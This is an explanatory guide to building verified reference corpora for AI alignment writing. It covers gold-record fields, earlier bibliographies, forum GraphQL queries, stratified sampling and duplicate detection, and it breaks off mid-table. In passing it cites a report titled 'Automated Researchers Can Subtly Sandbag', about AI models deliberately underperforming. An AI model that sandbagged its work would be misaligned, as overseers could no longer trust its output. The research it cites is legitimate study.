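# Building verified reference corpora from alignment forum posts, blogs and preprints

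## What a verified reference corpus is and why alignment writing needs one

A verified reference corpus is a set of bibliographic records that someone has checked, field by field, against the sources. It provides ground truth for checking whether a citation is real and describes its source correctly. For journal articles, large public indexes already largely serve this purpose. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, is harder to cover because much of its research appears on web forums, personal blogs and company websites, where no publisher registers the title, authors or date.

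Suppose a language model answers a question about "prosaic" AI, meaning powerful AI built without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and cites Paul Christiano, "Prosaic AI alignment", LessWrong, 2026, with a link. A human or automated grader has to decide whether the citation is right. The link opens a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, with "Prosaic AI alignment" in the title and Christiano's sentences in the body. But Christiano, a founder of the Alignment Research Center, published the essay on his personal blog in November 2016. The linked post is *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later* by Morgan S (2026), which quotes the essay to look back at it on its tenth anniversary.

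A single mark of "right" or "wrong" fits this case badly, because the grader is really facing four questions:

- Existence: did anyone ever publish this work?
- Description: are the title, the author and the date correct?
- Address: does the link lead to the work?
- Support: does the work say what the model claims it says?

Christiano's essay exists, and the citation gives its title and author correctly, but the date is ten years too late and the link leads to someone else's post. Whether the essay supports the citing text depends on what that text claims. A reader who follows the wrong link might even find the right passage quoted there.

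With a reference corpus, a grader can settle existence, description and address by comparing the citation with a record. To judge support, somebody or something has to read the work. The corpus can only supply the text, but that still helps a lot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes results on MisCiteBench, a collection of 6,350 expert-validated wrong citations from 254 fields. Verification was nearly perfect when the cited source was accessible, but accuracy fell to between 66 and 80% when it was behind a paywall. Forum posts rarely have paywalls, but some get deleted, and a checker should have similar trouble without their text.

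Keeping the questions apart also matters because models make different kinds of mistake. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* summarises a study by Ansari (2026), who coded 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. Two thirds were total fabrications, and 27% were citations with partly corrupted details. The paper argues that checking web addresses catches every kind in Ansari's scheme, since each produces a nonexistent or invalid address. The Christiano citation would pass such a check because its address works. According to the literature reviewed in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), when models cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI, a registered document code, wrong most often.

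### Where alignment research appears

The Alignment Forum is a website for technical discussion of alignment. According to the EA Forum's topic page on it, the site opened in beta in July 2018 and launched under its present name on 29 October 2018, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. In a launch announcement that the EA Forum quotes, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal, but that the internet had changed that choice.

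LessWrong is older and larger than the Alignment Forum, and its readers are interested in reasoning as well as AI. The two sites share software and a store of posts. A post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so one post can have two correct addresses, but most LessWrong posts never reach the Alignment Forum. The EA Forum is a separate site of the effective altruism community, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its writers discuss AI safety alongside subjects such as global health, and they often post the same text there and on LessWrong.

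Outside the forums, researchers post preprints (papers made public before peer review or without it) on arXiv, a free repository. Some write mainly on their own blogs, as Christiano did in 2016. Organisations also publish on their own sites. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a separate blog for its alignment research, as does the nonprofit Redwood Research.

The formal alignment literature relies on forum and blog posts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists "Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag", a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, among the arXiv papers it cites. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites a LessWrong post from June 2026 and reports from the same Anthropic blog. Anyone who checks the bibliography of an ordinary alignment paper will find entries like these and needs a way to handle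 them.

### DOIs and the scholarly indexes

People usually check a reference by starting from its DOI (digital object identifier). The publisher registers this code with an agency, along with a description of the document and its web address, and agrees to update the address if the document moves, so that the DOI still leads to it. Most scholarly publishers use an agency called Crossref, and anyone can query its descriptions.

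OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are search indexes that gather records from Crossref, preprint servers and publishers, and link each work to its authors and the works it cites. Both list what their feeds contain, with no separate decision about what counts as published.

A forum post normally has no entry in any of the three indexes, because when a user publishes on LessWrong, no one registers a DOI or deposits a description for the indexes to collect. The page carries machine-readable tags for title and author (Morgan S's post has both), but these disappear if the page does. The main exception is a post that also has a version on arXiv, in which case the indexes list the preprint but usually not the post.

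Gaps in an index are dangerous for a reference checker because a real source missing from the index looks the same as an invented one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited references produced by several models, using Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar to verify them. Those indexes are a sensible choice for academic writing in general, but searching them for a genuine Alignment Forum post would most likely return no match.

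The problem appears even in the mainstream literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) looked for references in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and this search matched 95.1% of them. Some references had no match even in years before language models were in common use, and manual inspection suggested formatting errors or items that the main databases do not cover. The paper therefore does not judge individual references. It uses the unmatched rate from before language models as a baseline and counts only the excess as hallucination. This is a reasonable way to estimate a rate over millions of references, but a grader cannot use it to check whether a particular post exists, and the baseline would surely be higher in a field that cites forums and blogs.

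*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reached a similar result by hand in the computing education literature of the ACM, a professional society for computing. Most of the references that looked suspicious were metadata mismatches, valid variants or ordinary irregularities, though the paper confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. A checker who treats every failed match as a hallucination will mostly accuse honest authors.

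Indexes also contain incorrect entries. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a Semantic Scholar entry that cut a title off at "for natural", where the arXiv original continues "language generation tasks". It also found a Google Scholar entry for a conference paper that does not exist. The listed authors had no such paper at the conference, and no similar title turned up anywhere. So an index entry is a useful lead, but it is not enough to verify a reference.

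### The Alignment Journal

Part of this difficulty would go away if more alignment research had a formal publisher, and in 2026 a group of researchers began trying to provide one, the Alignment Journal. Its statement of features and policies describes a field scattered across conferences, workshops, journals and forums, with no canonical home. The editors write that posting online is extremely fast but the feedback is uneven, and that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. They are arguing for their own project, but any bibliography in the field shows that the work is scattered.

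The Alignment Journal plans to give its articles bibliographic features that forum posts lack. It intends to register DOIs, use ORCID-type identifiers (personal codes that tell researchers with similar names apart) and obtain an eISSN, the standard code for an online periodical. Its rules also require each submission to be available on arXiv or one of four other preprint repositories, and the published article becomes a permanent "version of record" that does not change.

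*Proceedings of ILIAD* describes a smaller forerunner, a conference journal that its organisers meant to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. The journal's first issue contained nine workshop papers.

The new journal may not reduce the problem much. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions, and its homepage lists four papers under review and none published so far. The editors expect to decline benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and agenda or position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and for now they are unlikely to review work on governance. Much forum writing falls into these categories. Posts from the past decade will also stay outside the journal unless their authors rework them as papers.

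The announcement illustrates the problem. It appears on the journal's blog and as a linkpost on LessWrong (a forum post that mainly points to a text on another site). The LessWrong page lists nine authors, most under what look like full names, one as "JessRiedel" and one only as "agucova".

### The fields of a gold record

Each entry in a verified corpus is called a gold record. It describes one work, meaning a piece of writing regardless of where it appears. Each appearance of the work at a web address is a copy. The other fields record who wrote the work and when, which version of the text the record describes, and the evidence for these details. The table lists the fields, using a newly opened record for Christiano's essay as an example.

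| Field | What it holds | "Prosaic AI alignment", at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The title, and an internal number that depends on no website | "Prosaic AI alignment" |
| Copies | Every known address, each marked as original, cross-post (a copy on a second site, usually the author's doing) or linkpost | Christiano's blog; forum copies still to look for |
| Authors | The byline exactly as it stands, with account names kept apart from legal names | Paul Christiano |
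| Dates | The publication date of each copy | 19 November 2016 for the blog |
| Revision | Which saved state of the text the record describes, if the author changed it later | Not yet known |
| Capture | A dated copy of the page, from a web archive or from the corpus builder | None yet |
| Evidence | For each field above, the page or capture that supports it and the day of the check | Morgan S's post, for title, author and date |
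| Status | Candidate, verified or disputed | Candidate |

The evidence row distinguishes a gold record from an entry in an ordinary reference manager. At this stage, the only evidence for the date of Christiano's essay is a statement by another author writing ten years later. The date is probably right, but the builder should check the blog before calling it verified. The essay also shows why each field needs its own evidence. Its web address contains "prosaic AI control" where the title has "alignment", perhaps because the title was changed, so a program that compared the two would wrongly flag a good link.

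A record can acceptably remain a "candidate" for a long time while the corpus builder looks for other copies or an archived page, because a corpus that marks its doubtful entries is safer to use than one that presents them as verified. A record is "disputed" when two pieces of evidence conflict, such as when two copies of a text list different authors.

### Who uses such a corpus

The most demanding users of a verified corpus are people who test models' citations. They need references known to be genuine, and they often alter these to make the false ones. *CiteAudit* (2026) altered verified citations in controlled ways to produce 1,000 title errors, 1,000 author errors and 500 errors in other fields such as venue, year and identifier. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test for programs that verify citations, has 2,526 entries and drew its source papers from DBLP, an index of computer science publications.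 Its hardest cases include near-miss titles, which are close to what happened with Christiano and Morgan S. *HALLMARK* covers only bibliographic details, not whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, which requires the full text. In tests like these, errors in the supposedly genuine references make the scores wrong too. For example, a model that gives the correct date loses a point if the answer key has the wrong one.

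People writing literature reviews need to know whether two entries in their notes are the same work, and which copy to cite. Builders of search tools could look up each reference before showing it to a user, because models with web access still fabricate references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that even models given real search results fabricated between 3 and 13% of the web addresses they gave.

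No published test appears to score models on how well they cite alignment forum posts. This conclusion is tentative, since a small test could easily exist only as a forum post, which scholarly indexes would miss. The closest work is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which generated 2,671 questions using 53 documents from Anthropic's blog, 33 from Redwood Research's, 25 essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and some other material. Each question describes a high-stakes scenario in which the model must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The questions don't test whether the model can name the source of the scenario or its author.

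Models may be poor at reproducing references to forum posts. Niimi (2025), cited in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found that models reproduce a reference more accurately the more often other papers have cited it, with accuracy following roughly the logarithm of the citation count. Most forum posts collect few formal citations, but models may also learn about them from copies and discussions across the web, and so reproduce these references better than their citation counts suggest.

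## Existing collections and how records are gathered

At least four projects since 2020 have collected alignment writing in bulk, and a corpus builder can start from their lists. None made gold records. Their makers wanted to cover as much of the field as possible and mostly accepted titles, authors and dates as a website or an organisation supplied them.

### Four earlier collections

In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) presented a bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. They kept it in Zotero, a free reference manager, and released copies as spreadsheets. One aim was to help donors judge research organisations, so they tried to find every article, book, white paper and manuscript produced from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that worked at least partly on safety. They found about 360 items.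 They collected about 570 others less systematically, including older works, papers from other institutions and blog posts, and they describe their selection of blog posts as "very haphazard".

To fill gaps, they emailed the organisations, almost all of which replied, and searched existing review articles. They tagged technical work "TechSafety", work on forecasting, governance or strategy "MetaSafety", rejected papers "NotSafety", and borderline papers to look at again "AmbiguousSafety". Keeping the rejected papers was sensible because later users can see which papers someone has already considered and turned down.

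*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* records the source of one field, the citation count. A Zotero plug-in fetched most counts from Google Scholar, and a code before each number shows whether the plug-in or a person supplied it. Another code marks the few cases where the plug-in confused two papers and a person corrected the count. A gold record needs similar codes for its title, authors and date. The released data stop in December 2020. A licence added in May 2021 lets anyone reuse them with credit, as long as any derivative carries the same licence.

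Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, criticised earlier catalogues, including a website built on Riedel and Deibel's data, as incomplete and out of date. Their own dataset covered forums much more extensively. It included 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, along with blogs, wikis, interview transcripts and newsletter summaries. They also collected more than 28,000 LessWrong posts, which they used only as a baseline. They took the forum text from GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading the same posts, on 21 March 2022 for their analysis and again on 4 June for the published dataset. They left out posts tagged "event", which people use to arrange meetups.

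For arXiv, they began with Riedel and Deibel's list and added two other bibliographies, papers from the newsletter and some they found themselves. The number of arXiv papers in this collection fell sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising, so they suspected that they had missed recent work. They trained a classifier on titles and abstracts to distinguish the alignment papers from other papers cited in them. It reached an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would score a random alignment paper above a random cited paper about three times in four. They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's cs.AI (artificial intelligence) section and kept those that scored above 75%.

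This step added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number collected by hand. Kirchner and colleagues chose the cutoff by looking at how forum posts scored and by inspecting individual papers, but they do not report how many of the added papers are about alignment. Off-topic papers do little harm in a reference corpus, because they still exist and their titles are still correct. But any claim about "citations to alignment research" would depend on a fairly weak classifier.

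Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, maintain this dataset's successor, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. The May 2025 copy has 14,271 rows. It includes whole blogs but only "selected posts" from LessWrong and the EA Forum, and its README gives no selection rule. Every row has seven fields: an identifier, the source, title, authors, full text, web address and publication date. Nineteen more fields appear only where they apply. Forum posts can have karma (the score from readers' votes), vote and comment counts, and tags. arXiv papers can have a DOI, a journal reference and subject categories, and two other fields hold modification dates.

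StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* is the closest of the four to a set of gold records, but it still needs checking. Even the recommended citation in its README has a faulty arXiv number. By 2026 the hosted copy was out of date, and the public scraper code had become more useful than the rows. The file listing shows 302 commits, or saved changes, so anyone who uses the rows should record which commit they came from.

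*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (Corm, 2026) describes the newest collection, which one person built with a language model. Corm first asked Claude for as many AI safety papers and existing lists as it could find, which produced about 350 papers, and then gathered some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about AI safety, and recorded the year, authors, a summary and tags for each. The database holds close to 4,000 papers, more than those figures add up to, perhaps because some were added later. Corm warns that the method underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version. Readers can suggest missing papers on the site, and Corm has since begun work on adding forum posts, starting from StampyAI's code.

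| Collection | How items got in | Evidence for individual fields | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Emails to organisations, review articles | Citation counts only | Data stop in December 2020 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Whole forums and blogs, older bibliographies, a classifier | None described | Fixed in June 2022; StampyAI continues it |
| *AI Alignment Research Dataset* | Whole blogs, selected forum posts, chosen papers | A source and an address for each row | Hosted copy out of date; code public |
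| Corm | Citations to about 350 starting papers, then Claude's judgement | None described | Open to suggestions; few forum posts |

All four collections lack the evidence and status fields of a gold record, so nobody can trace a wrong date to its source. This hardly matters for training a model on 14,000 documents or finding something to read, but it matters in an answer key. The collections also don't group copies of a work under one entry, so the same essay can appear several times. Every row taken from them should therefore enter the new corpus as a candidate.

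### Inclusion rules and the sampling frame

Before collecting anything, the builder should list every work that could enter the corpus. This list is called the sampling frame. A work missing from it cannot be selected, however carefully the builder samples.

Riedel and Deibel's main rule was that concern about transformative AI must motivate the work. They excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it without that concern. In the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a researcher named Jacob showed how hard this rule is to apply. The database included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers robust, but left out "Common Corruptions and Perturbations", which had the same first author, appeared in the same year and had four times the citations. He said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

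Riedel replied that the list leaned towards safety organisations, especially small ones, because they tended to answer emails. The compilers had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers. Riedel also thought that several of the DeepMind papers should probably be removed. Jacob objected that judging motivation could make the bias worse, because a compiler may rely on an organisation's name to guess its authors' motives. Riedel asked for a better rule that two non-experts could apply in their spare time, but Jacob didn't have one ready.

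A citation corpus can mostly avoid this argument. It needs the works that people and models might cite when they discuss alignment, whatever moved the authors to write them. The builder can therefore use rules that two people would apply in the same way, for example:

- every Alignment Forum post between two stated dates;
- LessWrong and EA Forum posts with an AI tag, plus a random draw from the untagged ones;
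- arXiv papers in stated categories, plus any arXiv paper that the chosen posts cite;
- every post on a fixed list of blogs.

The rules should also cover awkward cases, such as whether a comment counts as a work. LessWrong comments have their own URLs, and people cite them.

The choice of sampling frame can reverse a finding. Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a drop they couldn't explain. Across all organisations, the drop was smaller, from 92 to 82. When they also included blog posts and other web content, the count rose from 125 to 161. They declined to draw a conclusion about the field, which seems right given how unevenly they had collected the blog posts.

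### Querying the forums

LessWrong and the EA Forum let programs read their data through GraphQL, a query language that returns only the fields the user requests. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* (Rice, 2018) explains it to beginners. Each forum has an interactive page for trying out queries and a separate address for programs. The forums have changed their software since 2018, so old examples are worth testing on the interactive page before use.

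Field descriptions are scarce. *lesspub-schema* (2025), a third-party package by MayESchaefer that reproduces part of both forums' data structure, documents one of its 7,391 items. Often the only way to learn what a field contains is to request it for a few familiar posts and compare the returned values with the posts' web pages.

This query asks the EA Forum for one post by its identifier:

```
{
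  post(input: {selector: {_id: "22HhT9n2ZzCnyCmDj"}}) {
    result {
      _id
      title
      slug
      pageUrl
      url
      postedAt
      baseScore
      user { username displayName }
    }
  }
}
```

The same post appears in *eaforum 260506*, a third-party copy of the forum's posts whose name suggests a date of 6 May 2026. The table gives the copy's values for this post where available, and otherwise describes what the column holds across the whole copy. A topic rule would reject this post because it is an annual review by a Dutch effective altruism group, but every post has the same fields.

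| Field | What comes back | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `_id` | 22HhT9n2ZzCnyCmDj | Save it with this copy; it identifies the post on this forum |
| `title` | "EA Netherlands: 2025 in Review and Plans for 2026" | Keep it exactly; at least one post in the copy has an empty title |
| `slug` | ea-netherlands-2025-in-review-and-plans-for-2026 | Keep it for matching addresses, and don't treat it as the title |
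| `pageUrl` | An address on the forum's site for bots | Add the public address, which is the one people cite |
| `url` | Blank, or an address elsewhere | If filled, check whether the post is a linkpost |
| `postedAt` | A 24-character date and time | Save all of it before shortening it to a date |
| `baseScore` | Karma, from −54 to 715 across the copy | Save it with the time of the request, because votes change it |
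| `user` | Account name and display name, blank for some posts | Enter them as the byline, without assuming a legal name |

The address in the `pageUrl` row could easily lead a grader to mark correct citations as wrong. According to *Forum update* (2023), automated traffic was slowing the EA Forum down, so its developers set up a second site for bots with the same data and planned to redirect bots there. A corpus built from that site would contain addresses that almost no human writer uses, so correct citations would fail to match if the grader compared addresses literally.

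To list a whole forum, a program should request the identifiers of all posts through GraphQL. In *Database dumps of the EA Forum*, a member of the forum's staff recommends this over using the all-posts page, which the site closes to crawlers because they would click "load more" a thousand times. The safest approach is to request posts one month at a time, overlap the months by a day, and drop repeated identifiers. If a month returns exactly the maximum number of posts allowed, the program has probably missed some and should request that month again in shorter periods.

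By September 2026, LessWrong also documented a simpler way to read its content. Most of its pages have a version in Markdown, a plain text format with light marks for headings and links. A program can get a post from `/api/post/[id]`, and there are similar routes for comments, tags, users and sequences (ordered sets of posts). This method is better for reading individual posts than for listing a forum, because the list routes return at most 100 items and the documentation describes no way to get the next 100. It also describes no route to old revisions. The `compact=1` option is best left off when building a corpus, because it drops some heavy images, tables and mathematics that a later check may need.

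Kirchner and colleagues took their forum text from GreaterWrong's pages. That works, but it adds another program between the forum's database and the record, so errors in displaying or parsing a page can end up in the data. Where the forum accepts direct queries, a builder should use them and keep GreaterWrong as a second source for posts that look wrong.

### Papers, blogs and organisations' websites

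arXiv has its own interface for programs. A program sends either a search, such as all papers in cs.AI, or a list of arXiv numbers. For each paper it gets back the title, authors, abstract, categories and two dates, one for the first version and one for the version returned. If the authors have supplied a DOI or a journal reference, those come too.

Kirchner and colleagues used this interface to download the whole cs.AI section, where they say most alignment papers on arXiv appear. But their own paper's main category is cs.CY (computers and society), so a search limited to papers with cs.AI as their main category would miss it. Anyone building a corpus should therefore search several categories and follow the citations in forum posts.

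A gold record should list both the date a preprint first appeared and the date a journal published the paper, each attached to its own copy, so that a grader can accept either. Riedel and Deibel used the first date until a journal published the paper, then replaced it with the second. Their example is "Cheating Death in Damascus" by Levinstein and Soares, which had been available since at least 2017 but was formally published in 2020. Under their rule, a model that cites the 2017 version would appear to have the year wrong.

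Blogs have no common interface. *alignment research dataset*, a mirror of Kirchner and colleagues' software, lists separate scripts for WordPress, Medium, the writer Gwern Branwen's site and blogs written in Markdown, and one for all other blogs. Such a script downloads a page and picks out the title, author and date from known positions. If the blog's owner redesigns the site, the script may start saving the wrong text without any error message. After each run, somebody should compare a few pages from every blog with the records.

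Collecting whole blogs also brings in posts on other subjects. Kirchner and colleagues kept every post from the blogs they chose, so their dataset has 278 posts from Qualia Computing, which is mostly about consciousness, and only 43 from the blog of Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. For a citation corpus, it makes sense to download everything and apply the topic rule afterwards, keeping the rejected posts with a tag as Riedel and Deibel did.

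Organisations usually list their publications on their own sites. Riedel and Deibel found that these lists were rarely up to date and were hard for programs to read, so they asked organisations to publish machine-readable bibliographies. A reply in the comments to Riedel and Deibel suggests that this would save less work than it seems. Zotero can create a full entry from a DOI or arXiv number in one click, or from a title in two or three. The slow parts were corresponding with authors and deciding how to classify each paper. Zotero's lookup rarely works for forum posts, and the builder still has to check each Zotero entry against the paper.

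### Raw responses and field logs

A collecting program should save the raw response to each request, exactly as it arrived, along with the fields it extracted. It should also record the address or query it used, the time in UTC and whether the request succeeded. A builder who finds a mistake in the program can then correct the fields from the saved response, without going back to a page that may have changed.

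The mirror of Kirchner and colleagues' code shows part of this practice. It contains the original spreadsheet of papers and a folder of raw web pages from Distill, an online machine learning journal. Their paper gives the number of LessWrong posts as 28,259 in the text and 28,252 in a table, and doesn't explain the difference. A complete log could show whether it came from a few removed duplicates, two separate runs or a typing error.

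Documentation is also worth saving, because it can change. In June 2026, the example commands in LessWrong's documentation used the site's real address. The September copy uses "localhost" instead, the name a computer uses for itself, so a copied command would look for LessWrong on the user's own machine. Someone who had saved the June instructions could still make sense of a program written in June.

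The log should give a source for each field in a record, because the fields often come from different places. For example, a mirror of the EA Forum lists the announcement of Riedel and Deibel's database under the account "Jess_Riedel", posted at 16:03 on 22 December 2020, while the first line of the post gives both authors' names. Here the log should list the mirror as the source for the account and the time, and the post's text as the source for the authors. It should also note that the mirror gives no time zone, so the builder still needs to fetch the forum's own timestamp. If the mirror turns out to get times wrong, the builder can search the log for every date that came from it and recheck only those.

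The log should also record who or what made each decision, because a program reading a value from GraphQL, Claude judging a post to be about alignment, and a person comparing a record with the page are different kinds of evidence. Normally, only a person's comparison should move a record from candidate to verified, although a builder may reasonably trust the forum's own database for fields such as identifiers.

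### Why famous posts dominate, and how to sample

A full harvest produces tens of thousands of candidate records, too many to check by hand. The builder has to select some, and the easy ways of doing so all favour well-known work.

Selecting by karma openly favors widely read posts, since a post with many votes has had many readers. The bias is less obvious with tags, but readers add many of them, so a post that few people open is probably more likely to have none. Bibliographies built from earlier ones inherit their gaps. Kirchner and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel's list, and Corm asked Claude for existing lists before following citations. A paper that the first compilers overlooked was therefore less likely to turn up later. Corm also required three citations to the starting papers, which puts research with an unusual set of references at a disadvantage.

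Different measures of popularity also favour different subjects. *EA EDA looking at forum trends across 2023* ranked topics on the EA Forum by several measures, and the rankings mostly agreed, but criticism of effective altruism and its organisations appeared only in the ranking by number of comments. A corpus of the most commented-on posts would therefore contain more arguments about the community than a corpus of the most upvoted posts.

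As Niimi's result for much-cited papers suggests, a corpus of famous posts would probably make a model look better than it is.

Stratified sampling corrects for this. The builder divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. Suppose group *h* contains *N<sub>h</sub>* of the *N* posts in the frame, and a model cites a share *p<sub>h</sub>* of the sampled posts from that group correctly. The estimate for the whole frame is then

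*p* = Σ (*N<sub>h</sub>* / *N*) × *p<sub>h</sub>*

so each group counts in proportion to its real size, whatever the number of posts drawn from it.

In an invented example, a sampling frame contains 10,000 posts, 500 of them famous, and a model cites 80% of the famous posts correctly and 20% of the others. A corpus of only famous posts would give the model a score of 80%, but the true figure is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%. If the builder draws 200 posts from each group and averages the results, the score is about 50%. Weighting each group by its share of the frame gives an estimate close to 23% from the same 400 posts.

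Drawing extra famous posts has a drawback. The table shows the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) for three ways of drawing 400 posts in this example.

| Posts drawn | Standard error, all posts | Standard error, famous posts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 at random, about 20 of them famous | 2.1 points | 8.9 points |
| 100 famous, 300 others | 2.2 points | 4.0 points |
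| 200 famous, 200 others | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |

The sample in the middle row is a good compromise. It is almost as accurate as a simple random draw for the forum as a whole, and more than twice as accurate for the famous posts, which people cite most.

A builder would also divide the sampling frame by site and year. Karma bands should be relative to other posts from the same year, because the number of voters changes as a forum grows or shrinks. The builder should fix the bands on one day and save the karma values used, or nobody will be able to reconstruct the weights later. The corpus should store each record's group and its chance of selection.

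Weighting cannot correct for a group that the builder never sampled. If an existing corpus contains only famous posts, the builder has to go back and draw some obscure ones. Weighting also cannot recover posts missing from the frame, including any that their authors deleted before the first query, but older collections can help find them. Kirchner and colleagues collected every Alignment Forum post that GreaterWrong showed in June 2022, so a builder can compare those addresses with the forum's current list. A post that appears only in the older collection is probably no longer public, and it belongs in the frame as a candidate, with its old address and the text saved in 2022.

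## Identifiers, cross-posts and duplicate copies

A harvest often returns several addresses for the same text. Until somebody groups them, a builder can't tell how many works the sampling frame contains, and a grader may reject a citation because it points to a different copy. Riedel and Deibel's announcement of their database is a good case to practise on because searches find the post on seven hosts and its opening on an eighth.

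| Copies | Post identifier in the address | What joins them to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, Alignment Forum, GreaterWrong | 4DegbDJJiMX2b3EKm | A note near the top, "Cross-posted to EA Forum" |
| EA Forum, its site for bots, GreaterWrong's EA Forum pages, a mirror run by Nuño Sempere | S7x3ztfd9h8ux68wN | A note near the top, "Cross-posted to LessWrong", missing from at least one copy |
| Podbean, a podcast host | None | Only the text |

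The eight copies make 28 pairs. Comparing identifiers settles the nine pairs within the two groups, but the other 19 need different evidence.

### From an address to an identifier

The builder first puts every address into a standard form. Host names are not case-sensitive, so a program can make them lower case. It can also drop a leading "www", follow redirects, and then remove tracking codes and anything after a # sign, unless that part identifies a comment. The rest of the address has to keep its capitals because the forums' identifiers mix upper and lower case. A `commentId` in the query should also stay, since it identifies a comment, which may count as a separate work.

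The program then extracts the post identifier. LessWrong's documentation for programs lists several kinds of address besides the ordinary one, which comes first here:

```
/posts/[id]/[slug]
/api/post/[id]
/api/sequence/[id]/post/[postId]
/api/rationality/[slug]
```

The sequence address contains two identifiers, and the post's identifier comes last. A program that took the first 17-character code would merge every post in a sequence into one record. The address under `rationality` contains only a slug, the readable form of a title, so a program has to look up the post to get its identifier.

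An identifier is meaningful only in combination with the database that issued it, so the program needs a short, manually written table that maps each host to a database. The table must use full host names, because GreaterWrong shows LessWrong posts on its main site and EA Forum posts on a subdomain. The announcement's seven full copies then reduce to two keys, which a builder might write as `lw:4DegbDJJiMX2b3EKm` and `ea:S7x3ztfd9h8ux68wN`. The key omits the slug, so a citation with the right identifier and a slightly wrong slug still matches.

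### Cross-post notes and link fields

Nothing in the two keys connects them, but *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* carries the author note "Cross-posted to EA Forum" on LessWrong and "Cross-posted to LessWrong" on the EA Forum. Such notes join the two groups and confirm 12 more pairs as cross-posts. Each note names the other site, so the notes don't show which copy is the original.

For newer posts, the forums' data may record the cross-post, which would be better than relying on a note. In September 2022, the EA Forum added an option to cross-post drafts automatically to LessWrong, or from LessWrong to the EA Forum, and to keep later edits in sync. Docs.rs' *List of all items*, the index of a third-party description of the forums' data, includes a type called `FMCrossPost`, whose name suggests that the software stores the connection. The index doesn't explain the type, so a builder would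 need to request it for a known cross-post to see whether it contains the other site's identifier.

Riedel and Deibel posted in December 2020, when authors still had to copy the text and add the links by hand. Some forgot, and the copies could come to differ. For example, the EA Forum version of the announcement ends its definition of a white paper with a note that Zotero's term for it is "report", but GreaterWrong's copy of the LessWrong version lacks that note. Mirrors can also lose the cross-post line. A text extraction of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* post on Sempere's mirror lacks one, although the identifier in the address still identifies the post correctly.

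The `url` field, which holds an outside address, is harder to interpret. *Link-posting is an act of community service*, a guide for EA Forum users, tells them to use the same link icon in the editor for cross-posts and linkposts, although only cross-posts copy the whole text. A filled `url` field therefore shows that the post has a source elsewhere, but not how much of that source the post copies.

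The guide also asks people other than the author to get permission before copying a whole article, though anyone may post a link. A full copy on the forum is therefore some evidence that the author agreed to it, but it doesn't show that the account that posted it belongs to the author.

Many web pages also contain a canonical link, a tag in the page's code that gives search engines the page's preferred address. This tag is often enough to identify a duplicate. A reader of the guide asked whether filling in the forum's link field sets the tag, but no reply is posted below the question. The builder should read the tag from each page and save it as separate evidence. The tag can be wrong, since a site may put the same one on every page by mistake.

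### Comparing titles

Titles help find possible duplicates that share no identifier or link. A program usually ignores capitalization, punctuation and site names when comparing titles. If two titles match, it should then check the texts, because different works can share a title such as "Open Thread" or "Introduction".

Requiring copies to match on publication date as well as title does more harm than good. The announcement of an essay contest on criticism of effective altruism appeared on the EA Forum on 1 June 2022 and on LessWrong the next day, according to the list of linking posts below *Link-posting is an act of community service*. A same-day rule would miss this pair. The list also shows 276 points for the EA Forum copy and 17 for the LessWrong copy, so the two could fall into different karma bands. A builder who samples by karma needs a fixed rule for such works, for example using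 the highest band that any copy reaches.

### Comparing text by shingles

To compare two texts, a program can break each one into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of words. With five-word shingles, the phrase "in this post we present the first" gives three:

- in this post we present
- this post we present the
- post we present the first

Each text becomes a set of shingles, and the program counts how many the two sets share. For sets *A* and *B*, the Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by the number that appear in either set:

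*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The containment of *A* in *B* is the share of *A*'s shingles that also appear in *B*:

*C*(*A* in *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, but containment depends on which text comes first. The table compares a post of 5,000 shingles with three invented texts.

| Text compared with the post | Shingles in it | Shared | Jaccard | Containment in the post |
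|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy with a 40-word header | 5,040 | 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| An excerpt with a fifth of the text | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
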